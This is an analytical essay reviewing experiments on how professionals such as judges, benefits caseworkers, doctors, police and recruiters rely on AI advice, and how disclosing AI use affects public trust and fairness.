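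The Pakistani barrister Salahuddin Ahmed gives the warning in the headline of Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026). The trial offers some reassurance, but it cannot show whether he is right, because nobody checked whether the judges decided the cases correctly.

### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are better evidence of how much judgment the judges kept. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted the tool to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, they handed over substantive work, such as working out the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end.

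Targeted training moved judges towards using a model to improve and summarise text and away from asking it general legal questions, where it is most likely to invent an answer. This is good evidence that professionals can learn which tasks to give a model. But general legal questions still made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations. Judges also delegated in one prompt in five, which is a lot for people whose job is to judge, unless they examined the answers closely and rejected the bad ones.

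The trial did not test whether judges kept their own judgment. The researchers did not record what a judge thought of a case before consulting JudgeGPT, and they did not compare the tool's answers with the rulings that followed. A judge who signed every draft unread would also resolve more cases without working longer hours, and the rulings would be just as readable. The increase in resolved cases is therefore about as consistent with judges deferring to the tool as with judges keeping their own judgment.

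### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

To learn whether professionals accept good advice and reject bad advice, researchers need questions with known answers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote such questions about SNAP, the US food-benefits programme formerly called food stamps. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims.

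Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on errors found in official audits of the programme. One asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, a deduction that raises the benefit. The answer is yes for an elderly or disabled client and no for other adults. A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

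| Chatbot | Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Poor | 53–73% | 57.1% |
| Medium | 80–93% | 73.2% |
| Good | 96–100% | 76.3% |

Caseworkers did better with even a poor chatbot than with none. With a good one, their accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher than that of colleagues working alone. For clients, that could mean fewer missed deductions and application mistakes.

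However, the gains levelled off as the chatbots improved. Caseworkers with a good chatbot did only three points better than those with a medium one, and about 20 points worse than if they had copied every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and it was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. On the hard ones, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered 65% correctly, compared with 22% for the control group, but they still rejected the right answer 35% of the time.

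This is the best support for the claim that ignoring good advice is a serious failure. If a caseworker wrongly overrules the chatbot about an elderly client's taxi fares, the client will have less money for food. A review of the office's AI errors would not include her case, because the chatbot was right.

Wrong suggestions also did a lot of damage. The researchers measured this on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the share of suggestions that must be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

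| Question difficulty | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% | 56% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% | 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 45.3 points, from 75% to 29.7%, while a right one raised it by 10.4 points. The researchers describe the drop as about two thirds, though it is closer to 60%. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the gains and losses cancel when 10.4 × *p* = 45.3 × (1 − *p*), so the chatbot must be right about 81% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy. On hard questions, a chatbot could be wrong most of the time and still help, because caseworkers working alone got so few answers right that wrong suggestions could not lower accuracy much.

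The company Nava has built a real chatbot for caseworkers like these. On a sample of the study's questions, it got 85% right in multiple-choice form and 76% in open-ended form. If it is no more accurate on easy questions than on the rest, it would help caseworkers little on the easy ones and might make their answers worse. The 81% threshold is only a rough guide, though, because just four of the 35 questions were easy.

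If an office told staff to use the chatbot only for questions they find hard, it would miss some mistakes, because a person who has confidently misremembered a rule thinks the question is easy.

The caseworkers also judged the chatbot poorly, and their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and they did not follow a good chatbot significantly more often than a bad one. They kept enough independence to disagree with the chatbot often, but they did not use that independence to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

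That is a problem for the hopeful view, which depends on professionals choosing correctly which answers to reject. Gosciak and colleagues blame the plateau on a lack of trust, and propose showing caseworkers the chatbot's overall accuracy or quoting the relevant policy. Quoting the policy seems more promising. A caseworker who simply trusted the chatbot more would accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones, but if she could see the policy, she could at least check each answer against it.

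The experiment was easier than real work in that caseworkers did not have to write prompts or read long answers. Even so, they took about as long per question with the chatbot as without it (a median of 37 seconds and 38 seconds, respectively). It was harder in that the researchers asked them not to use search engines or other tools, which in a real office might have saved them from some of the wrong suggestions. A check of whether participants were reading the instructions carefully was failed by 37% of them. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because real caseworkers are also distracted, which seems reasonable.

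### Doctors with an assistant listening in

Doctors showed a similar mix of gains and errors in a trial of simulated primary care. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family physicians in Spain to hold 20 spoken consultations each with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor its output.

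Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain was smaller for the diagnosis they put first (57.0% compared with 47.8%) and could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant, so doctors were not using it to rush.

The researchers also ran the assistant in the background for doctors who could not see it, which allowed them to separate over-reliance from errors that doctors would have made anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not, so only the difference of 17 points could be due to the assistant.

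Even that difference is uncertain. It comes from 98 consultations, and the plausible range runs from a reduction of about 3 points to an increase of about 37. A trial this small could easily miss a serious effect, so it doesn't show that the doctors were safe from over-reliance.

The unadjusted counts suggest that the doctors were not very selective, since right and wrong suggestions influenced them by about the same amount. Seeing a wrong suggestion raised the share who gave that diagnosis first from 40% to 57%. If the suggestion was right in all the other consultations, seeing a right one raised the share from 64% to 82%. The assistant helped overall because more of its suggestions were right than wrong.

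The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. This matches the pattern among the caseworkers, but Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same trial got wrong. Each case had only about three unassisted attempts on average, so a few unlucky attempts could make a case look hard. Accuracy would then seem to improve with the assistant even if the assistant had no effect. Similarly, a few lucky attempts could make a case look easy, and accuracy would then seem to fall with the assistant.

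The trial probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases and told all the doctors not to look anything up. An unassisted doctor seeing a patient can normally check a guideline or ask a colleague. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Police officers and advice they already agree with

If professionals often reject advice without being able to tell whether it is right, they may be relying on their own first impressions. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *'Just like I thought'* (2023) with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, which was not a language model, recommended one of them.

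The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would naturally prefer. For the cash-machine robbery, officers preferred the place near the motorway because they expect such robbers to escape in fast cars. The system recommended the preferred place in some cases and the other place in the rest, with or without a short explanation.

When the recommendation matched officers' professional intuition, their trust in it averaged about 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. When it did not, their trust averaged 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one, but the explanations made no statistically significant difference. The odds that an officer followed a recommendation were a little over a quarter higher for each extra point of trust.

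Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and instead follow advice that confirms what they already thought. The first claim goes further than the evidence. Average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for advice that went against officers' intuition, and the gap between the two kinds of advice was at most about half a point. The researchers also left out of their analysis a group that had received no recommendation. Without that group, it is hard to tell how often the system changed an officer's choice, because an officer who goes to the motorway when the system recommends it may have been going there anyway.

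Experienced professionals plausibly tend to overrule a system that contradicts their intuition, which both helps and hurts the case for professional judgment. An officer who knows how robbers escape can overrule a faulty system, as supporters of human review hope. But she is also likely to overrule a sound system when robbers take a route she doesn't expect. If her intuition includes a stereotype about who commits crime, it will be hard to correct with a fairer system.

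The same tendency limits what human review can achieve in a benefits office. A caseworker who checks the model's recommendations against her own sense of the case will catch errors she would not have made, but she is much less likely to catch errors she would also make, such as assuming that back injuries usually heal within six months.

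## The case that AI use costs professionals the trust of the people they serve

Suppose the caseworker uses the model well. She reads the file first, catches the model's mistake about relapsing conditions and reaches the right decision. Her office requires every letter to end with a line saying that staff prepared it with the help of artificial intelligence. The warehouse worker reads that line and concludes that nobody looked at his case.

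On this view, people see a professional as less authoritative when they know she used AI, even if her decision is sound. An applicant may think that his caseworker can't do the job herself or didn't care enough to, and he may wonder who will answer for a mistake. He then has less reason to follow the instructions in her decision letter. In medicine, this loss of authority could cancel the benefit of a better AI-assisted diagnosis, because patients who doubt their doctor may not take the treatment she prescribes.

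### Doctors in advertisements

Much of the evidence concerns fictional family doctors. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a doctor, like one a practice might put on a billboard. One group saw no mention of AI. Three other groups saw the same advertisement with a statement that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. All participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

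| Rating (1 to 5) | No mention of AI | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount. The differences among the three uses could be due to chance, so the study does not show that people mind AI in diagnosis more than AI in paperwork.

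The penalty for disclosing AI use was modest. The largest fall in perceived competence was 0.27 points, equivalent to about one participant in four rating the doctor one point lower and the rest giving the same rating. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, by up to 0.46 points. Reis and colleagues describe the effects as relatively small but argue that they may matter because patients who trust their doctor tend to report better results from treatment.

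The penalty for administrative use is odd, since using AI for scheduling doesn't make a doctor worse at medicine. People may be reacting to any mention of AI, or to the strangeness of a doctor advertising it. An advertisement also gives people little other information about the doctor. A patient who has spent fifteen minutes with a careful doctor has better evidence of her competence than one sentence about software.

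*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty in a later experiment. It analysed answers from 1,030 US adults, who each saw advertisements for three doctors. In half of the groups, all three doctors used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, while in the others all three never used them. People shown the doctors who used AI rated them as less warm and less competent. They were also less inclined to follow these doctors' treatment plans and more inclined to seek a second opinion. The penalty did not clearly depend on the doctor's age, gender or race.

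The comparison probably overstates the penalty, because a promise never to use AI may attract people who dislike it, and most doctors make no such promise. The penalty was also weaker on questions about giving up time or money. After allowing for the other factors, AI use accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to follow the treatment plan, but only 3% for how far people would travel to see the doctor and 1% for how much they would pay. Part of that gap may come from implausible numbers people typed in, including a travel time of more than 10,000 minutes, though the researchers removed the most extreme answers.

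In this experiment, the penalty was larger among participants under 45 on nearly every measure. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it does not support the idea that the penalty will disappear as a generation of patients used to AI grows up.

### Admitting it and getting caught

Professionals outside medicine also lose trust when they disclose that they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on disclosure by professors, supervisors and others. Trust fell in every experiment. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers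 who disclosed it 20% less.

Grading is the closest of these cases to an institutional decision, since a student has to live with the mark. According to Glessmer's (2025) summary of the paper, students had less trust in a teacher who had used AI than in one who had used a human teaching assistant, so they evidently didn't object only to the teacher delegating the work.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is keeping to the rules of their role, including unwritten ones. Because people expect professionals to follow these rules, breaking them reduces trust much more than following them increases it. If people assume that a teacher marks essays personally, a teacher who admits using AI to mark them has broken a rule, even if the marks are fair. If Schilke and Reimann are right, the penalty will shrink wherever AI becomes an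 accepted part of the job.

Ober reports that trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. Offices may therefore not be able to reassure people by adding a sentence about human review. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the professional disclosed it. But even if exposure reduces trust in a caseworker twice as much as disclosure would, she still loses less trust on average by keeping quiet, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Keeping quiet is riskier for her office, which sends thousands of letters. Somebody will probably discover the AI use eventually, and people may then doubt all the letters, including those she wrote herself.

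Evaluators who often used AI themselves still penalised others for using it. When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, they found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. If the penalty does fade, it is more likely to be because people think better of AI than because they use it more.

They also found that people trusted a human who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because patients seem to feel differently about doctors. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* reports a survey at one hospital department. Patients there had significantly more confidence in a doctor supported by a language model than in the model alone, presumably because they wanted at least some of a doctor's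 judgment. They had slightly more confidence still in a doctor without a model, but that difference could be due to chance.

### What the AI did, and when the doctor looked

The advertisements told people that a doctor used AI but not how. Two German experiments specified how, and the penalty largely depended on it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient in four eye-clinic visits, including an emergency with a detached retina and a check-up for glaucoma. The doctor used no AI, AI that only highlighted features of the retinal images ("descriptive support"), or AI that also suggested a diagnosis ("diagnostic support").

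The first experiment had 489 participants. The second had 570 and also varied whether the doctor assessed the images before looking at the AI's output or considered both together. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the doctor used | Trust in the decision, experiment 1 | Trust in the decision, experiment 2 | Willingness to follow advice, experiment 1 | Willingness to follow advice, experiment 2 |
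|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, together with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, after own assessment | n/a | 5.54 | n/a | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, together with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.42 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, after own assessment | n/a | 5.35 | n/a | 5.67 |

Trust fell below the no-AI level when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis before making her own assessment, but not when she saw it afterwards. Descriptive support did not lower trust in the first experiment and significantly raised it in the second. Participants also felt that a doctor who looked at the suggested diagnosis straight away was less likely to consider their individual circumstances.

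Participants' written comments help to explain the pattern. Many feared that doctors would rely on the AI, especially when tired or hurried, and several wanted the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They had come to the worry about anchoring on their own. The University of Würzburg's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (2025), the advertisement study, also suggests that people may be concerned about doctors trusting AI blindly.

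This seriously qualifies the view. If patients object mainly to the possibility that a doctor is over-relying on AI instead of thinking for herself, she may keep their trust, but only if she shows her independence. In these stories the patient learned the order in which the doctor had worked, and one participant was reassured precisely because the doctors stated their diagnoses first. A patient who sees only a line about AI at the foot of a letter does not know this order.

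The participants were also a narrow group. Their average age was about 25, around 70% were women, and most were part-time students with jobs. The AI analysed images, so applying the results to language models takes some guesswork. A summary of a benefits file resembles descriptive support, while a recommendation to refuse the claim resembles diagnostic support. An applicant might therefore accept a summary even if it left out the physiotherapist's note.

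### When the AI contradicts the doctor

Schaffernak and colleagues did not tell participants whether the AI agreed with the doctor. A doctor who forms her own view before consulting the AI will sometimes find that the AI disagrees, and must then decide what to tell the patient.

*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at Penn State University. They recruited 135 US adults for an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

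Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when the machine agreed with it. Disagreement made the medical question seem less certain and the doctor seem lazier. People who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans used the machine as a standard for judging the doctor, and their uncertainty rose especially sharply.

If a professional follows the AI, patients may suspect that she isn't thinking, and if she openly overrules it, some will suspect that she has missed something. Professionals who keep their own judgment will sometimes overrule the AI in front of a patient, so those who want them to keep it have to take this possible loss of trust into account. The researchers advise professionals to address the disagreement and explain it. A doctor might point out, for example, that the system's data come mostly from white Western patients and may not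 fit the patient she is treating.

The study is small, though, and its findings depend on subgroups. Agreement and disagreement had effects only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. The participants weren't ill, and the advice was mild. A patient who has known her doctor for years might side with the doctor. The experiment also compared agreement with disagreement, so it can't show whether patients trust a doctor less for consulting an AI at all.

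### Help that nobody mentions

AI use can instead increase trust in professionals when people do not know about it. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor about a rash, and the doctor replies with a lightly edited draft from a language model. If the draft is clearer and kinder than what he would have typed between appointments, she may think better of him.

An experiment by Shekar and colleagues, summarised by Glessmer, supports part of this. Participants rated AI-generated answers to medical questions as equal to or better than doctors' answers, particularly when the AI's answers were accurate. They also placed more trust in answers that carried a doctor's name. A reply written by a model and signed by a doctor could therefore benefit from both effects. Labelling an answer as coming from a doctor assisted by AI did not significantly improve ratings, so disclosing the AI's role did not bring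 the same benefit.

The otorhinolaryngology survey similarly contrasts two earlier studies. In one, participants did not know who had written each answer and rated AI and doctors about the same. In the other, participants saw the same answers under different labels and preferred those labelled as a doctor's. Since the wording was the same, the label alone must have lowered the ratings.

This weakens the claim that AI use in itself makes people trust professionals less. People dislike knowing that AI was used, but may well prefer the product when they don't know. Silence may still do harm. A well-liked answer can be wrong, as the title of Shekar and colleagues' paper, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, suggests. A patient who trusts a reply because she believes her doctor wrote it is also relying on care that he may not have taken. If she finds out from someone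 else that he used AI, he is in the position in which people lost the most trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

### Judges and their helpers

Courts depend on legitimacy more than clinics do, because their decisions routinely disappoint people, including perhaps half the parties to a lawsuit. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 US adults in roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone.

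| Rating | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Fairness of procedure (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Balance of positive and negative words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The judge who combined expertise with AI lost 0.08 points of legitimacy, a statistically significant but tiny drop. The scale may have understated the reaction because it included general statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and one story about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of the whole profession. The differences were much larger when participants picked words to describe what they had read, and the sharpest fall came when the judge relied entirely on the tool. As in the German eye clinic, people were fairly tolerant of AI as long as a person was still visibly making the decision.

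The abstract states that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-assisted decisions than White and Hispanic participants did. The results only weakly support this. Black participants rated legitimacy higher on average (3.30, compared with 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but those averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Racial differences in ratings of procedural fairness did depend on the combination of AI use and type of hearing, but that pattern is too complicated to read as a general preference for AI.

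Participants who believed that judges trust AI tended to trust it more themselves. This link was considerably stronger among Black participants than among White ones, a clearer racial difference than the previous one. Fine and colleagues take the link as a sign that judges' endorsement shapes public trust. But they did not vary how much the judge trusted AI, so the link may instead arise because people who like AI assume that judges like it too.

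A survey experiment in Kenya provides the best evidence that using AI does not cost courts the public's trust. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots* surveyed 2,246 people, a sample nationally representative by age, gender and region. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, so cheap legal research would be useful there. In one story, Martin rides his motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule forbids riding one there. The court decides whether he broke the rule, guided by legal research from either a human researcher or "a special computer program".

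On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the legitimacy of the court's decision at 3.49 with the program's help and 3.51 with the human's. The data were about 25 times more probable if the kind of helper had no effect than if it had one. Ratings depended much more on what the court decided, averaging 3.59 for decisions that followed the purpose of a rule and 3.40 for those that followed its literal text.

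The Kenyan result contradicts Fine and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They compared a judge who had help from AI with a judge who had no help, while the Kenyan researchers compared two sources of help. Some of the American penalty may therefore be for needing help at all. The wording may matter too, because "AI" or "ChatGPT" might remind people of invented court cases in a way that "a special computer program" does not.

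Still, American students preferred a human teaching assistant to AI for grading, so it can matter whether the helper is a person or AI. This may be because grading involves judging a person's work, whereas legal research is preparation for someone else's judgment. If so, a judge could disclose AI research without losing much trust, but would lose more by disclosing that AI had proposed a defendant's sentence.

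### Strangers, and tools of unknown quality

Nearly all of these professionals were strangers to the people judging them. The doctors in the advertisements had no history with the people who saw them, and the German researchers deliberately set their stories in unfamiliar clinics. Patients sound much less worried when they talk about doctors they know. Focus-group participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally expected their opinion of their provider not to change if the provider used AI. Many took AI use as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date, and some said their trust came from years of personal contact.

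People in a focus group may want to appear reasonable, and they can't always predict their own reactions. But it makes sense that learning a professional uses AI would affect people's trust less when they have known that professional for a long time. If so, a family doctor would lose less trust by disclosing AI use than a caseworker or a judge, whom most people meet only once or never meet.

Peer specialists, who support people with mental health or addiction problems, draw their authority from having lived through similar problems. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) discussed a proposed recommendation system in workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 people who use their services. They concluded that a model could sustain, strengthen or undermine this authority, depending on how workers introduced and used it.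 A worker who reads generic advice from a screen may no longer seem to be speaking from experience. The workshops explored expectations and did not measure trust before and after real use.

The experiments on doctors and judges also gave participants little or no information about how good the AI was, so they had to guess, and many would have guessed pessimistically. NEJM Clinician describes a study designed to examine this, in which 3,000 US adults imagined that an AI system had diagnosed a rash. They saw two versions of the visit and chose the one they trusted more. The versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how the AI performed compared with clinicians, whether respected organisations had vetted it and whom its training data represented. This conjoint design lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices when several change at once.

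In this design, trust depends on the tool's record as well as on the presence of a human. If people care a lot about performance, as the smaller penalty among Schilke and Reimann's more optimistic participants suggests, then telling them only that the doctor used AI leaves out a fact that could reassure them, that the AI is good at recognising rashes. An office whose tool had tested well could reasonably expect a smaller penalty if it also disclosed the results, but distrust would be justified if the tool were poor.

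### From lower trust to lower compliance

The claim about compliance is the most consequential part of this view and the least well supported, because none of these experiments measured compliance. They recorded ratings, choices between imaginary visits and answers about what people would do, and no participant had a real instruction to follow.

Even the evidence on intentions is mixed. In the 2026 advertisement experiment, Reis and colleagues found that Americans were clearly less willing to follow the treatment plan of a doctor who used AI. In the German experiments, willingness to follow advice never fell significantly below the level for a doctor without AI, even where trust did. The American participants were imagining a future plan from a doctor they had seen in an advertisement, whereas the German participants had just read that something was wrong with their eyes.

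Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that people follow alarming advice to be on the safe side, whatever they think of how the doctor reached it. They cite a study in which people trusted AI readings of mammograms less than doctors' readings but would still have had the recommended biopsy. On this reasoning, lost trust is more likely to affect compliance when the advice is reassuring, or when treatment is a nuisance and its benefit is years away. A patient who would go straight to hospital with a detached retina may never start blood-pressure tablets. Many participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' own study also scored near the top of the scale, which may have hidden some differences.

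A rough calculation shows how far compliance would have to fall to outweigh the benefit of better decisions. In the Spanish trial of simulated consultations, doctors' lists of diagnoses included the right one 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it. If 80% of patients follow their doctor's advice when no AI is involved, then about 50 in every 100 (0.623 × 0.80) have a correct diagnosis on the doctor's list and act on the advice. With the assistant, compliance would have to fall to about 67% to bring that number back to 50. The German results don't suggest a fall that large, although the calculation ignores the harm to patients who follow wrong advice.

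Trust matters less for compliance where people have no real choice. The warehouse worker needs his benefit, and a defendant can't choose a judge who never uses AI. In these institutions, distrust is more likely to appear as complaints, appeals and grudging cooperation. The appeal rate in Pakistan's courts did not noticeably rise as judges took up JudgeGPT. This is one of the few relevant records of what people did, but it is weak evidence about disclosure, because most litigants presumably did not know whether their judge had used the tool.

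Better evidence would have to come from studies of ordinary work. According to epocrates, Duong and colleagues, who interviewed consumers about AI in healthcare, have called for studies of whether such findings hold during actual AI-supported care. A benefits office could run a similar test cheaply by printing the line about AI on a random half of its letters and counting how many people in each half attend reassessment. If 80% of people normally attend, the office would need about 2,900 letters in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 77%.

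## The case that assistants entrench inequality

A test like that would give the office only an average. Overall attendance might fall by just one percentage point, because most people skip the line about AI, even if claimants whom the office has wrongly refused before stop turning up. Those who believe that assistants entrench inequality care more about who loses out than about the average.

Critics argue that some people are better able than others to fight a bad decision. A claimant with a lawyer will probably get a careless refusal reversed, but a warehouse worker without one may never learn that the assistant's summary of his claim left out his physiotherapist's note. Models also learn from human writing, some of which describes certain groups as less capable or less in need than others. A prejudiced model can affect cases in every office that buys it, not just one caseworker's files,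 and staff may assume its output is neutral because it comes from software.

An assistant can create a new gap between groups or carry an existing one into new decisions. Many studies show only that one of these could happen. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what professionals would have decided without the model, but they often lack this information.

### Biased advice and the person who checks it

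Many employers rely on a person to catch a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a poll in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested that safeguard with 528 people, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. The participants were US adults who take paid studies on the online platform Prolific, though some press reports called them recruiters. When asked about their background, their most common answer was that they had a little experience of hiring or managing staff.

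In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés for one job and choose three men to interview. Four of the men were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the version of the study. Names and club memberships signalled race, and a separate group of raters had judged the four work histories about equally good. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and a participant who rejected him had to favour one racial group by choosing two men from it and one from the other.

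Participants did the first task without recommendations. In the next three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that were unbiased, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either favored White men at the same rates as three real language models had when ranking similar résumés, or reversed those rates. The severely biased recommendations included both qualified men from one group and neither from the other.

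| Simulated advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured White men | High-status jobs: participants favoured White men | Low-status jobs: advice favoured White men | Low-status jobs: participants favoured White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49.3% | n/a | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against White men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
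| Severe, for White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was even-handed. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the AI's recommendations so closely that the remaining differences could be due to chance. They followed the advice slightly less only when the bias was severe, and even then they chose candidates from the favoured group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs.

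Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still heavily influenced by them. For high-status jobs, they were about 45 points less likely to favour White men when the AI recommended only the other candidates.

But the 90% figure comes from an unusual situation. The four qualified men were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose among them. A recruiter would have a reason to object if the software recommended a weak candidate over a strong one. Some participants were also hurrying, since they picked the unqualified man in 15% of the original tasks. The researchers excluded those tasks. The severe bias was also hypothetical. The moderate rows are closer to what a real tool might do, although not all of their shifts were statistically significant.

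However, ties are common in real hiring, and a reviewer who treats each of the assistant's suggestions as a sensible tie-breaker will not notice that they keep favoring the same kind of candidate. Each shortlist looks defensible by itself, so the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

The inequality in the experiment was new, because choices were balanced before the advice and lopsided after it. But in a firm whose recruiters already prefer White applicants, a tool with the same bias might change very little, and its main effect could be to make the recruiters' preference harder to challenge.

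### Advice that fits a stereotype

Even a fair model can lead to unfair decisions if the reviewer accepts its advice more readily about some people than about others. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends refusing 30 of 100 applicants from a minority group and 30 of 100 from the majority. The caseworker suspects minority applicants of exaggerating, so she accepts 27 of the 30 recommended refusals for them but only 18 of the 30 for majority applicants. She therefore refuses 50% more minority applicants than majority applicants, a disparity that an audit of the model alone would miss.

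Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for this pattern, selective adherence, in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw either an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it.

In the first experiment, 605 people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

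The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who are much more like the people who make such decisions for a living. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that timing explains the last result. They ran the study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, so civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. They may instead have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or they may be fairer than the general public when they judge a teacher. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first implies that the problem will return as memories of the scandal fade.

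The résumé experiment is hard to reconcile with selective adherence, the idea that people mainly follow advice that fits a stereotype. For high-status jobs, people followed the AI about equally whether it favoured White men or the other candidates. Severely biased advice for White men raised their share by 41 points from 49.3%, and severely biased advice against them lowered it by 40. For low-status jobs, recommending only White men went against the stereotype, yet it moved people at least as far as advice that fitted it.

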